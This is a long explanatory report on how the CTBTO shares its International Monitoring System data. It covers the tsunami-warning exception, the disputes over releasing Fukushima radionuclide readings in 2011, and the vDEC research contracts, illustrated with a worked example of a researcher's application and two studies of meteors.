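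Ozaki does not mention CTBTO data, which makes it hard to accept the strongest claim made for them. Chile's foreign minister, Alfredo Moreno, said in the same 2012 issue of *Spectrum* that Japanese authorities had confirmed that data from the test ban's stations "triggered public alerts within minutes" and allowed many people to reach higher ground. The agency may have used recordings from some IMS stations in its first estimate, but Ozaki attributes the important corrections to the buoys. He also lists calculating the true magnitude faster among the agency's most important tasks, and distant seismic stations could help with that.

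In 2011 the CTBTO itself claimed only that its data had helped centres to alert Japan's neighbours and the wider Pacific quickly. This is plausible, since the centres were receiving the data and had more time to use them, but the CTBTO gave no figure for how much later the alerts would have come without its stations.

### Why states accepted the exception

Some members objected before the vote in March 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, they read the secretariat's duty to supply data to States Parties as excluding everyone else, while the United States and others replied that the treaty doesn't forbid giving data to other organisations. By approving the trial, the members accepted the American reading for this one purpose, though a strict reader could argue that the approval also fits the narrower reading, because the centres belong to signatory states.

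Others feared that the CTBTO would turn into a disaster agency before the treaty had entered into force. This fear led to the sentence about not diverting the Commission from its task, and it is why the agreements give priority to verification. An internal paper estimated that providing raw data from some stations would cost at least 250,000 dollars a year, about a quarter of one percent of the 2005 budget.

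Brazil and Argentina had a more political worry. They argued that the United States would have less reason to ratify the treaty if it received IMS data around the clock for tsunami warning. The arrangement is unlikely to have made much difference, though, because the United States already received the data as a signatory and its Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999.

China and Israel, which were usually cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the release. The scale of the disaster made a refusal hard to defend, and the terms made agreement fairly safe. Members had insisted that the data serve a humanitarian purpose and go to clearly defined recipients. If data leaked, the secretariat would have only a few organisations to question, and it could end its contract with any of them.

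The work of a tsunami centre also keeps it out of disputes over nuclear tests. Its staff have to decide within minutes whether an earthquake threatens a coast, and the earthquakes that do are usually larger than magnitude 7, whereas North Korea's biggest test registered 6.07. The centre issues public warnings about waves, so it never has to announce whether a tremor was an explosion, which is the judgement governments most want to keep for themselves.

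Still, the centres continuously receive the same kind of recordings that would reveal a nuclear test, and only the contract forbids them from searching those recordings for explosions. Members could accept this because the governments of the countries concerned could already search for explosions lawfully through their National Data Centres.

### What stayed closed

The new arrangement gave university seismologists no access to the recordings, because warning centres must not pass them on. Researchers inside a centre may use the recordings to study tsunamis, but they need permission from Vienna to publish anything that would let a reader recognise the data. These restrictions make it harder for outsiders to test the CTBTO's claim of a three-minute gain, because they cannot freely compare its recordings with those from open networks. The public receives warnings but no data, and the exception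 did not cover the radioactivity measurements that states and scientists wanted after the Fukushima reactor accident.

Before 2005, members had met at workshops in London, Berlin and Sopron to discuss other humanitarian uses of the data, such as warning airlines of volcanic eruptions with infrasound data and directing relief after earthquakes. The Arms Control Association found that most observers in Vienna doubted the tsunami decision would serve as a precedent for these uses. In 2012 Moreno was still arguing that the data could reach many more universities, laboratories, observatories and emergency services, even in Chile, though he put part of the responsibility on the member states.

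The 2006 decision covers only seismic and hydroacoustic stations. *15th anniversary of the 'Tsunami Agreement' between UNESCO and CTBTO* (2025), a conference poster about UNESCO's tsunami programme, describes growing recognition that infrasound data are valuable for warnings. Adding infrasound would probably take another decision by the Commission.

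## Fukushima in 2011 and the call to publish radionuclide data

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 also cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and radioactive material began to escape the next day. *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou, 2011), a paper by CTBTO staff, reports that the monitoring network found traces of it in about 1,600 air samples from more than 40 stations over the following three months. Members had agreed to give tsunami centres seismic and underwater sound data, but they had no such arrangement for radioactivity data, so the secretariat, which sent its readings to governments every day, could not give them to the public. Meanwhile, people as far away as Europe were rushing to buy iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

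### The first reading at Takasaki

The nearest IMS radionuclide station is in Takasaki, more than 200 kilometres south-west of the plant. A machine there draws air through a filter for 24 hours, lets the filter sit for another 24 while natural radioactivity from radon decays, and then measures it for 24 more. It sends a preliminary result every two hours during the measurement, so the first result arrives about 50 hours after sampling starts. That schedule suits a search for faint traces of a secret test, but it is slow for an emergency.

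The CTBTO dates the first detection at Takasaki to 12 March, but the log of Finland's National Data Centre, reproduced in Moring (2021), *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*, suggests a later date. The filter that started collecting air on 12 March was measured from 14 to 15 March. For the first 18 hours, the detector found only natural radioactivity. It then detected iodine and caesium on the morning of 15 March, Japan time. A clean filter doesn't become radioactive halfway through a measurement, so the detector must have been responding to contaminated air that had entered the building.

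Stoehlker and colleagues agree that this filter was clean and that the concentrations the software calculated from it were unreliable. So the CTBTO's date is probably the day the machine began collecting the sample, and the plume seems to have arrived three days later.

Mikael Moring was one of the people who had to interpret this signal as it came in. When he reached his office in Finland that morning, he found an automatic alarm and told colleagues it was false. About an hour and a half later, he wrote to them that the detector was measuring iodine and caesium in the air around it. He then sent an explanation to colleagues abroad to spare them the same confusion.

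Power cuts also left the detector without cooling, so nobody could use it to measure the filter from 14 to 15 March, which turned out to be the most radioactive of all. The first usable measurement came from the next filter, which the operator kept on the detector for about an hour. It indicated 15 becquerels of iodine-131 per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), at least two million times the few millionths of a becquerel that the station can normally detect. Staff in Vienna told the operator to carry a radiation meter and not to touch the filters, and had the airflow cut to a third to limit further contamination.

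### Daily reports to governments

The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna began forecasting the plume's path before it had good readings. Once a day its staff ran a transport model forwards from 12 March to three days ahead, and posted the maps and animations on the secure website. Since they did not know how much radioactivity was escaping, they assumed a steady release with a total equal to that of a one-kiloton nuclear test in the atmosphere, about 10¹⁶ becquerels. The model also ignored rain and radioactive decay. It could predict when the plume would reach a station, but not how strong it would be there.

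The forecasts did well on timing. The CTBTO claims that they were 95 percent correct and that the material mostly arrived within hours of the predicted time, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the 95 percent. The material reached the west coast of the United States on 16 or 17 March and Iceland 12 days after the accident. By day 15 stations all over the northern hemisphere had detected it, and by 13 April so had stations in Australia, Fiji, Malaysia and Papua New Guinea. Stoehlker and colleagues report that most stations were back to normal by the middle of June.

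At the time, 120 member states were using their access to the data. CTBTO press releases said that experts in more than 1,200 institutions received the data. In the September 2011 issue of the CTBTO's magazine *Spectrum*, however, Wolfgang Weiss of Germany's radiation protection office wrote that there were almost 1,200 authorized users. His figure is more plausible, given how few authorized users there were even in 2025.

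The public learned of these reports in the week after the earthquake, when the journal *Nature* revealed that the CTBTO was sending its members detailed daily readings and could not publish them. A few days later, Declan Butler's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* included interviews with scientists who had access to the readings. By 18 March, people were publicly calling for the readings to be released, according to AFP's *Nuclear specialists share Japan radioactivity data* (2011).

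On 17 March the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for the data, and the CTBTO announced the next day that it had begun sharing readings and analysis reports with them. It also said it was granting access to more scientific institutions on request.

On 25 March the CTBTO briefed its member states, with staff of the IAEA, the WHO and the World Meteorological Organization present. By then the IAEA had given it estimates of how much radioactivity the plant was releasing. According to the CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*, these estimates let its experts forecast amounts as well as arrival times. The CTBTO announced the improvement on the day that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon held a video conference with the agencies about their response to nuclear accidents.

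### Why the secretariat could not publish and a government could

Butler reports that the secretariat could release radionuclide data about nuclear tests, but that members had not agreed to give it a role in nuclear accidents. Changing that would have required consensus in the Commission, and some members were opposed.

Lars-Erik De Geer, then research director at the Swedish Defence Research Institute and a former head of the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit, told Butler that some states wanted all the data classified.

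Sharing the data with the IAEA and the WHO was easier and took about a day. Weiss writes that the request came from member states as well as from the IAEA's director-general, Yukiya Amano. Both agencies are made up of governments, and most of these were already entitled to the readings, so the data reached few new countries.

A member state had more freedom to use the data, because Article II does not make clear whether its duty of confidentiality covers a caesium reading from a reactor accident. De Geer believed that Swedish law let his country do what it wanted with the data, though he called their confidentiality a "grey zone". Gerhard Wotawa of Austria's weather service believed that Austria had the right to use the data, and Austria did not wait for the Commission to settle the question.

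Because people in any country can read a website, one willing government could inform the whole world. The others could keep the secretariat from publishing the data, but they had no practical way to stop Austria from doing so, apart from complaining to it.

### Austria goes first

Austria's Central Institute for Meteorology and Geodynamics (ZAMG) ran the country's National Data Centre, so it received everything the CTBTO sent out from Vienna. It also had its own transport model, similar to the CTBTO's. Wotawa, who had worked at the International Data Centre until 2009, managed ZAMG's response. His team had the model running before television showed the first explosion at the plant on the morning of 12 March.

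Alexander Kmentt, director for disarmament at Austria's foreign ministry, recalled that the ministry agreed to publish after "a very short discussion" once it became clear that the CTBTO had relevant data. Peter Rickwood, a former CTBTO press officer, interviewed him for *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Rickwood connects the decision with Austria's strong opposition to nuclear power and its memories of the 1986 explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl.

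ZAMG put maps, forecasts and CTBTO readings on its website. Visitors downloaded a few terabytes a day, and most came from Japan, followed by the United States and then Austria. The bulletins also explained how to interpret the readings. *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (Wotawa, 2011), the bulletin for 25 March, reported that 24 stations had detected the plume and warned that the instruments were so sensitive that a detection did not mean the radioactivity was harmful.

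Germany and the Philippines followed. Weiss's office, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), operates an IMS station near Freiburg and had access to all the CTBTO's analyses. Its website, which normally got 30,000 hits a day, got more than a million in the first week of the crisis. After what Weiss calls a national decision, BfS published analyses and readings alongside results from Germany's own monitoring stations. In the Philippines, the national nuclear research institute released measurements from the IMS station at Tanay, and Vietnamese media reported them regularly.

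Japan also allowed readings from its own station, at Takasaki, to be published. *CTBT高崎放射性核種観測所の粒子状放射性核種の観測結果* (2015), a report by the Japan Institute of International Affairs, records that the institute's disarmament centre had posted the station's results on its website since just after the accident, with permission from the foreign ministry, Japan's national authority for the treaty. Japan had the most to fear from embarrassing readings, so its consent weakens the idea that a host state will always want such data kept secret, although by then everyone knew that the plant was leaking.

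Publishing other countries' readings is a bigger step than publishing one's own. BfS's *Trace analysis worldwide*, a web page dated 2018, has graphs of iodine and caesium levels at nine stations, only one of them in Germany. Two are in the mainland United States and one is in Dubna, Russia. The graphs show processed results, so a physicist could use them to follow the plume but would need the measured spectra to check how the CTBTO had identified each isotope.

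By the CTBTO's count, more than 600 news outlets cited its data in the days after the crisis began, and television networks showed animations that CTBTO staff had made for member states. Rickwood notes that the CTBTO's press office also spent a lot of time with reporters, although it could not give them the readings.

### What the isotopes revealed about the reactors

An ordinary radiation meter measures the total dose at one place. The IMS stations identify individual isotopes, and from their proportions analysts can infer a good deal about where the material came from and what had happened to it. This mattered in March 2011 because radiation levels at the plant were far too high for anyone to inspect the reactors directly.

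Analysts could first confirm that the source was a reactor by comparing two caesium isotopes. Fission produces caesium-137 in both bombs and reactors, but caesium-134 builds up in reactor fuel over a long period, and a bomb makes very little of it. At Takasaki the two were present in nearly equal amounts, which fits a reactor and rules out a nuclear test as the main source.

The ratio also helped to describe the fuel, because it depends on how long the fuel has been in use. After Chernobyl it was between 0.5 and 0.6. At Takasaki it stayed close to 1, so Stoehlker and colleagues concluded that most of the material came from the same type of source throughout. But the share of another isotope, caesium-136, varied, which may mean that batches of fuel with different histories were involved.

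Fuel gives off tellurium at temperatures above about 1,000°C, so the CTBTO's experts could tell from the early appearance of tellurium-132 at Takasaki that fuel had been damaged soon after the earthquake and tsunami. The isotope loses half its radioactivity in about three days, so almost none would be left in fuel that had been in a storage pool for months. Its detection was therefore evidence of damage to the cores of reactors that had been running until the earthquake.

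The extent of the fuel damage was harder to judge. De Geer told Butler in the first week that a large meltdown had apparently not yet occurred. The readings showed high levels of iodine, caesium and xenon, which escape easily, but not of zirconium or barium, which the Chernobyl explosion had thrown into the air. He thought that the operators had vented steam and that hydrogen had then exploded inside the buildings, but he warned that more data might change the assessment. Weiss later wrote in *Spectrum*, however, that niobium-95 and ruthenium-103 had been an early sign of a meltdown in one or more reactors.

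Fuel in three reactors had melted. De Geer's mistake is understandable, because a filter in Takasaki can only catch what leaves the plant. Stoehlker and colleagues found small amounts of zirconium and barium in later samples and concluded that the solid material had been well contained. Low zirconium levels in the air therefore could not prove that the fuel was intact.

The IMS filters catch particles, so they also missed the iodine that was a gas, which takes activated charcoal to trap. The CTBTO's staff corrected for this with figures from the Ring of Five, an informal network of European authorities with more than 150 samplers. The Ring of Five had found that about 77 percent of the iodine-131 was gas, so the IMS filters were catching roughly a quarter of it. Anyone calculating the dose people had received would have to multiply the published iodine readings by about four.

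### Estimating how much had escaped

Governments outside Japan wanted to know how much radioactivity the plant had released, which can be estimated by combining station readings with a transport model. Suppose the model predicts that a release of 10¹⁶ becquerels would produce a certain concentration in California, and the station there measures five times as much. The plant must then have released about 5 × 10¹⁶ becquerels, if the model has the winds, rain and timing right. Any error in the predicted dilution carries over directly into the estimate.

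ZAMG published such an estimate on 22 March and was, according to Wotawa, the first institute in the world to do so. It used the Takasaki reading of 16 March for a first calculation and readings from the IMS station in Sacramento, California, for a second. It estimated releases of 4 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 4 × 10¹⁶ of caesium-137 over the first few days. The iodine alone was 40 times the total release the CTBTO had assumed in its forecasts.

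The Sacramento data also allowed an independent check on the plant operators' account. Wotawa argued that iodine and caesium could not have reached California so early unless the reactors had released them by 12 March, much earlier than the operators had first reported.

Experts at first disagreed on the scale of the release. In KUNC's *Built For Bombs, Sensors Now Track Japan Radiation* (2011), Wotawa said on 24 March that the daily release was comparable to Chernobyl's, but that the effects on land were not, because winds were blowing much of the material out to sea. Harry Miley, a physicist at an American government laboratory, told the same reporter he guessed the levels were more like those at Three Mile Island, the much smaller American accident of 1979. France's radiation safety institute had published figures similar to ZAMG's on 23 March, and the Japanese authorities did so on 12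 April. Their agreement supports Wotawa on the order of magnitude, though a calculation based on a damaged detector and a handful of readings could not be very precise.

Schöppner, Plastino and colleagues later refined these estimates in *Estimation of the time-dependent radioactive source-term from the Fukushima nuclear power plant* (2012) by working out how the release had changed over time. They used IMS readings from around the world and assumed that the accident was the only source of the iodine and caesium in them.

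The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, received the CTBTO's readings for 15 March to 24 May 2011. *Response of CTBT Radionuclide Monitoring System to the Fukushima Accident* (Weiss, 2013) reports that the committee used the ratios between isotopes to describe what the plant had released and to assess how much radiation the public had received.

### The call to open the data

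In June 2011 the CTBTO held a scientific conference in Vienna with about 800 participants. In his opening speech, executive secretary Tibor Tóth promised to share the benefits of the system widely and mentioned a new data centre that would give outside scientists access by contract. The CTBTO's *Scientific Advances in CTBT Monitoring and Verification* (2022) includes the speech. On 13 June, three days after the conference ended, *Nature* published Geoff Brumfiel's article "Researchers call for nuclear data release".

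Those who wanted more openness asked for different things. De Geer wanted everything "totally open". Weiss, who also chaired UNSCEAR, hoped that the CTBTO would share its radionuclide data and forecasts with scientific committees, researchers and the general public. He wanted an agreement that set out the conditions and divided the work, with the CTBTO supplying checked readings and forecasts, and health and radiation agencies explaining the risk. Wotawa asked above all for guaranteed access in future accidents, closer cooperation among the agencies and a review of the nuclear accident conventions adopted after Chernobyl.

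De Geer and Wotawa had worked for the CTBTO, and Weiss had advised the German government during the treaty negotiations. All three already had the data, so they were arguing for other people's access.

Their best argument was that people need facts in an emergency and will act without them if they have to, as the rush for iodine tablets in Europe showed. According to Wotawa, ZAMG's openness caused no panic and no international outrage. He believes a lack of information disturbs people more than information does. Weiss describes a very positive public response in Germany. Both men were judging their own decisions, though, and they had good news to report. Levels outside Japan were far below anything harmful, and nobody has yet had to publish IMS readings that gave people good reason to be afraid.

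Weiss pointed out that meteorologists could also use data on the plume to improve their models, for instance by explaining why some material had crossed so quickly into the southern hemisphere. Better models would help the CTBTO find the source of a suspicious release, so it would benefit from sharing the data.

Opponents of publication could point out that the data were easy to misread. Moring, a specialist who had every spectrum, at first mistook a real signal for a false alarm. The CTBTO's reports could also mislead, because for technical reasons the software gave some very short-lived isotopes a half-life of 9.9999 years. One was iodine-132, whose true half-life is a little over two hours. A journalist who took the listed figure literally could have reported that the contamination would last for years. Analysts also added so many comments to the first samples that the centre had to adjust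 its software to handle them.

These are good reasons to publish readings with explanations, as ZAMG did, but weak reasons to keep them secret. De Geer's early view of the meltdown still reached the public through *Nature*, but most readers could not check it because the readings were secret.

Kmentt called publication after a nuclear disaster a "no brainer" but said that data on a suspected nuclear test had to stay secret. Governments that want time to weigh the evidence before accusing anyone would probably accept that distinction. It was easy to apply in 2011 because everybody knew where the radioactivity came from, but it is much harder to apply when a station finds xenon of unknown origin. Somebody would have to determine whether the xenon came from a bomb before deciding whether to publish, and the states that want secrecy could insist on waiting.

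### What changed afterwards

The CTBTO's role in emergencies became more formal in 2012, when it joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, a group of international organisations set up after Chernobyl and coordinated by the IAEA. The committee maintains a joint plan for how its members prepare for and respond to a release of radioactivity. Under the plan, the CTBTO's readings and transport modelling help to assess the situation, according to its *Nuclear Emergency Response*. The CTBTO has also signed a practical arrangement with the IAEA.

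This settled part of the legal question. Moring told a Nordic seminar in 2021 that National Data Centres receive the data to verify the treaty, but that the joint plan makes the data legally available through the IAEA for dealing with disasters. The agencies would therefore not have to improvise in a new accident as they did in 2011.

The arrangement is between organisations, and by the CTBTO's account, informing the public is left to the agencies and member states. None of this is the open access that De Geer wanted, or the sharing with the general public that Weiss hoped for. Researchers did get access through the contract scheme that Tóth had announced, and they are still using the readings. In *Radioactivity of the atmospheric aerosols detected by CTBTO stations in Africa*, Niang, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) analysed the radioactivity that reached two African stations in 2011.

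The IAEA collected measurements from the Japanese authorities, 38 other countries and the European Commission. At first only its member states could see them, but it later put the raw data online for anyone to analyse, according to World Nuclear News' *Data on Fukushima radiation monitoring*. For Fukushima, the IAEA was thus more open than the CTBTO, the reverse of Gustafson's comparison in 1999.

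## The virtual Data Exploitation Centre and its contracts

The virtual Data Exploitation Centre, or vDEC, is the contract scheme that Tibor Tóth announced in June 2011. Scientists use it to get recordings from the archive in Vienna for a particular project. Access is free, but they must sign a confidentiality contract. The CTBTO has signed such contracts since 2011, according to a conference abstract, *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science and the virtual Data Exploitation* (2018). The rules on what scientists may do with the data come from a policy that the CTBTO's members had adopted years earlier for a narrower purpose.

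### A policy for scientists who worked for the secretariat

When the members reserved the data for signatories in 1998, the secretariat was still building the network. It wanted outside experts to help develop the system, but they could do little without data. At the Commission's thirteenth session, Working Group B accepted that the secretariat could ask scientific organisations for contributions, and that these organisations might need data for the studies. The detailed procedures followed at the fourteenth session. The CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* contains both texts.

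Under this policy, the scientists worked as contractors for the secretariat. An organisation had to explain in its proposal why it needed data. If the secretariat accepted the proposal, the research contract included a section on data access.

The members decided that contractors would not receive IDC products for "specific verification cases", or any bulletin to which the IDC had applied its event screening criteria. The CTBTO gives no reason for leaving out the screened bulletins, but the members may have feared that outsiders would mistake them for lists of suspected tests.

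### What vDEC added

vDEC introduced contracts specifically for access to data and let scientists propose projects for their own reasons. The old policy's wording allowed this, since it permitted use of the data for research on developing the monitoring system "or for the purposes stated in the contracts". The members who adopted those words were probably thinking of tasks that the secretariat had ordered. The CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* now lists tracking whale sounds and improving machine-learning methods for detecting events as examples of such purposes.

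Tóth announced vDEC during the debate over the Fukushima readings, though the CTBTO had probably started preparing it earlier. vDEC covers all four monitoring technologies, so a physicist can apply for radionuclide measurements as well as seismic recordings, but it gives the general public no access to the data.

CTBTO staff also argue that the scheme helps the organisation with its main job. They write in Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues (2023), *Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data Collected*, that research on whales or airborne radioactivity leads to better monitoring algorithms. An analyst looking for explosions has to recognise everything else the instruments pick up, and a marine biologist may know much more about whale calls than the analyst does. The 2018 abstract adds that data quality improves when many scientists examine the data.

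### The conditions

The CTBTO's web page for applicants, *vDec*, sets out conditions of use and refers to the members' text from the fourteenth session as the governing policy. The page and the text don't match completely. The table compares them, using the page as it stood in August 2026.

| Subject | Members' policy and procedures | Web page, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Scientific organisations | Organisations rather than individual researchers, "as a general rule" |
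| Who can request data | At most three authorized persons per contract | At most three, who must declare their nationality |
| Amount of data | Only what the contractor needs for the task | Only what the study needs, within limits of time and area |
| Use | Developing the IMS and IDC, or purposes stated in the contract | The same |
| Screened bulletins | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Passing data on | Not to third parties | Not to third parties |
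| Publishing data | Only as much as the scientific results require | Not in raw form; authors may publish results |
| Advance copy | Before any publication or presentation; the secretariat has five working days to object | Not mentioned |
| Disclaimer | Authors should state that the secretariat is not responsible for their views | Not mentioned; the CTBTO asks for an acknowledgement |
| End of access | When the contract ends | Not mentioned |

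In May 2025 this CTBTO page did not include the three-person limit, the nationality rule or the preference for organisations. The limit was already in the old procedures, so adding it to the page did not change the policy. The nationality rule is not in those procedures, and the CTBTO doesn't explain what it does with the information. The page used to offer access to "scientists and researchers" and now offers it to organisations.

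The two texts differ most on publication. The members said the restrictions would "not exclude the presentation of data" in journals and at scientific meetings, as long as authors included only what they needed to show their results. The web page bans publication of the data in raw form. An author could use the members' text, but not the web page, to defend attaching an hour of recordings to an article.

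The rule on advance copies is still formally in force. The members instructed the secretariat to write their procedures into every contract that gives access to data, and the CTBTO still refers applicants to those procedures. The paragraph that contains the rule also requires a disclaimer, and two recent papers that use IMS data, from 2024 and 2026, carry one of that kind. Neither paper's data statement mentions an advance copy, but a scientist who had sent one would have no reason to say so in print. The contracts probably still include the rule, but it is unclear how closely the secretariat reads what it receives.

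### From a volcanic eruption to a journal article

Suppose a volcano explodes on a Pacific island that had no instruments, and a university volcanologist wants to know exactly when the main blast happened and how strong it was. Infrasound travels at very roughly 1,000 kilometres an hour, so a station 3,000 kilometres away would record the blast about three hours later. Each IMS infrasound station is an array of several sensors, and she can calculate the direction the sound came from using the small differences in arrival time between them. With directions from several stations, she can check that the sound came from the volcano and then work back to the time of the blast.

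A researcher studying a volcanic eruption first has to find out whether her university will sign a contract, because the CTBTO does not normally accept individuals. She then fills in a web form and emails a description of the project. A request for all infrasound data from the Pacific would probably fail, so she asks for recordings from four stations over five days, including the days before the eruption so she can tell how noisy each site usually is.

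Staff of the International Data Centre check that the requested project is scientifically "viable" and fits the policy. The CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response. If the staff approve the request, everyone taking part in the research and the person legally responsible for the university have to sign the confidentiality contract.

The volcanologist's group has five members, including a colleague at another university. The contract can name only three of them as authorized persons, who may request data and get technical help from Vienna. The other two can still work on the project once they have signed. Until the colleague at the other university signs, the volcanologist can't send her the files, because that would be passing data to a third party.

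Once the contract is in place, the IDC may let the group request data through AutoDRM, the email system that the public could use until 2000. Otherwise, IDC staff send the data by hand. In both cases, staff check that the group receives only the data covered by the contract. If a researcher finds that a sound she is studying also reached a station in the Indian Ocean, and the contract doesn't cover that recording, the secretariat would have to propose an amendment before she could get it.

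After some months she has a draft with the arrival times, the directions and an estimate of the energy. She can include graphs of the signals but not the recordings. Before she submits the article, she sends a copy to the secretariat in Vienna. If the secretariat does not object within a week of receiving it, she has its approval. She would need the same approval for a conference talk. The procedures do not say whether she has to send the article again after revising it for a referee, or what she can do if the secretariat objects.

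The article appears with a disclaimer, an acknowledgement and a note that readers should apply to vDEC for the data. The researcher's access ends with the contract. The procedures do not specify whether she has to delete the files she already has, so that depends on the wording of the contract. If a critic later asks her to test a fifth station, she will need a new contract.

The whole process may take a few months, which is normal in science but would be far too slow in an emergency. In 2011 the plume from Fukushima reached Iceland in 12 days, and a scientist who applied for the readings on the day of the accident might not have had a reply by then.

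### How many contracts, and for what

According to the CTBTO, 28 vDEC contracts were active in December 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. Contracts averaged about two users each, so the limit of three does not seem to explain the low total. Governments had about 2,000 authorized users that year, more than thirty times as many. The CTBTO did not say how many contracts it had signed since 2011.

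Some of the scientists who would benefit most from vDEC do not need it, because they get the data through their governments. A seismologist at a national earthquake institute, for example, often works in or near a National Data Centre. The studies presented at the CTBTO's 2023 science conference therefore show how broad the uses of the data are, but not how many of them depend on vDEC. Participants had used IMS data to study avalanching glaciers in Italy, the heat of a volcano in Russia and the danger that volcanic ash poses to aircraft in Indonesia. Others had used them for earthquake catalogues in West Africa, where there are few instruments. The organisers counted new analyses of the Hunga Tonga eruption of January 2022 among the highlights.

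Whales and airborne radioactivity come up most often in the CTBTO's own accounts of vDEC. Meteors are also common, because a large meteor makes infrasound much as an explosion does.

### What two studies of meteors found

*Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (Clemente, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) examines how often infrasound stations detect fairly small meteors. The team used 296 fireballs (very bright meteors) that automatic cameras recorded over 11 years in Western Australia and California. The cameras give a meteor's path to within about 100 metres and its timing to a tenth of a second. The team searched the recordings of one IMS station in each region for signals whose arrival time and direction matched a fireball.

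The researchers found signals from 23 fireballs, 66 to 491 kilometres away. Three did not fit simulations of how the sound would have travelled through the atmosphere that night, which left 20 they were confident about, or 7 percent of the total. They had expected only the strongest fireballs to register at long range, but several weak ones did too. Winds, temperature and the angle between the meteor's path and the station seemed to matter more than the meteor's speed or energy.

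To estimate the energy, the team used a formula that goes back to measurements of nuclear tests. It relates the energy E, in thousands of tons of TNT, to the period P of the sound wave, in seconds:

log E = 3.30 log P − 1.89

A period of one second corresponds to about 13 tons of TNT, and doubling the period raises the energy about tenfold. Clemente and colleagues estimated energies from about 17 kilograms to 18 tons, far below the 500 tons the network can reliably detect worldwide.

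A meteor can make infrasound by pushing a shock wave outward from its path, like a supersonic aircraft, or by breaking apart and sending out sound in all directions. The team compared the shape of each signal, the height it came from and a model of how the meteor slowed down, and attributed ten of the 20 signals to each cause. The methods disagreed on six signals, and the team had to choose between them. This work is useful to the test ban's analysts, who need to recognise meteor signals in their data.

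*Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* (Fernando, Mialle and colleagues, 2024) used IMS data in a public scientific dispute. A fireball appeared off Papua New Guinea on 8 January 2014, and Siraj and Loeb argued that it came from outside the solar system. They used a tremor recorded by a seismometer on Manus Island to narrow the area where it fell to about 16 square kilometres. An expedition then recovered tiny metal balls from the sea floor there and reported that they were probably interstellar.

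Fernando and colleagues concluded that the tremor came from a vehicle. Similar signals were common at that station and much more frequent by day than at night. The direction of the signal swung by about 90 degrees in a minute, too fast for a distant source, and the changing direction matched a road that leads past a hospital. The vehicle had apparently driven up to the hospital and gone back a few minutes later.

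The team then used data from three IMS infrasound stations in Palau and Australia, between 1,700 and 4,900 kilometres from the fireball. The directions from these stations did not meet at a point. The best estimate of the fireball's position was about 170 kilometres from the reported location, with a 90 percent confidence area of 227,000 square kilometres, nearly as large as the United Kingdom. The expedition had sampled 0.06 square kilometres. The team concluded that the metal balls almost certainly had nothing to do with the meteor.

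The infrasound could not have settled the matter without the road analysis, because the reported location also lies inside that huge area. But it does show how little anyone knew about where to search. Pierrick Mialle, the second author, works at the CTBTO, and the International Data Centre calculated the three directions. The paper tells readers to get the data through vDEC, but does not say whether the team had a vDEC contract.

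### Whether other scientists can check the results

Many journals ask authors to say where readers can find an article's data, and usually accept third-party restrictions on access. Authors who use IMS data can do this by referring readers to vDEC. Ronac Giannone and Silber (2026) state in *The Role of Source Geometry and Atmospheric Propagation in Global Bolide Infrasound* that they used the data under licence and that others need the CTBTO's permission. They took their list of meteors from a public NASA database, and the software they used is free to download. A reader without that permission can therefore repeat everything except the step that starts from the recordings.

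Clemente and colleagues published energies for 21 of the 23 fireballs, so for those a reader can use the formula to work out the period they measured. But a reader would need the recording to check whether they measured it correctly, or whether a noisy stretch had led them to misjudge it. Small errors matter because the formula raises the period to the power of 3.30, so a period measured 10 percent too high makes the energy 37 percent too high.

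The dispute over the 2014 meteor is easier to check. Fernando and colleagues used seismic recordings that anyone can download from open networks, so a sceptic can use them to examine the supposed hospital trip. The sceptic would need a contract only for the infrasound data, which Fernando and colleagues say they cannot release under the data-sharing terms.

A determined scientist can repeat the closed part too, because the IDC keeps the original recordings and a published article usually names the stations and dates. A second team with a contract could ask for the same data. In one respect this is better than the common promise that data are "available from the author on request", since authors change jobs and lose files. But the second team needs an institution that will sign, and the CTBTO has to consider its project viable. The rules don't specify whether repeating somebody else's analysis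 counts as viable. If the team found a mistake, it couldn't publish the raw recordings either, so it would have to ask readers to trust its account over the first one.

An independent researcher or a retired professor would have more trouble, because the CTBTO normally accepts only organisations. A peer reviewer who wanted to rerun a calculation would also need the files. The members' policy allows authors to present data for peer review, but the ban on passing data to third parties makes no explicit exception for reviewers.

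Outsiders can't tell how strictly the secretariat applies its rules. In its 2025 account of vDEC, the CTBTO reported the number of contracts and users, but not how many applications it had rejected or how often it had objected to a publication. The procedures do not require it to give reasons, and they provide no appeal. So outsiders can't tell whether there are 28 contracts because few scientists want the data or because many try to get it and give up or fail. Nor can they rule out that some authors leave out a conclusion because they expect an objection.

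The power to object would matter most if a scientist criticised the CTBTO's own work. Suppose a team concluded from vDEC data that the IDC had given the wrong location for an explosion. The secretariat would read the article before the public did. Under the procedures, it should check only that the article is "limited to the reflection of scientific achievements". A finding about a wrong location clearly meets that test, but the team's opinion about which government caused the explosion might not.

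### The CTBTO's reasons

The CTBTO's basic explanation for the conditions is that the data belong to its member states and that it can release them only as the members have agreed. This explains why the secretariat cannot drop the conditions on its own, but it does not show that the members chose the right ones. The CTBTO gives no reasons for most of the individual conditions, though some of the reasons are fairly easy to infer.

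The limits on time and area stop a contractor from gradually copying the archive and running an open version of it. Each contract has three authorized persons, so the secretariat has few people to ask if recordings appear on the internet. The disclaimer keeps a professor's claim about an explosion from looking like a finding by the CTBTO, which matters because the organisation's members want to judge such events themselves. The CTBTO also supplies the data "as is", and it would not want to answer for a mistake caused by a faulty sensor.

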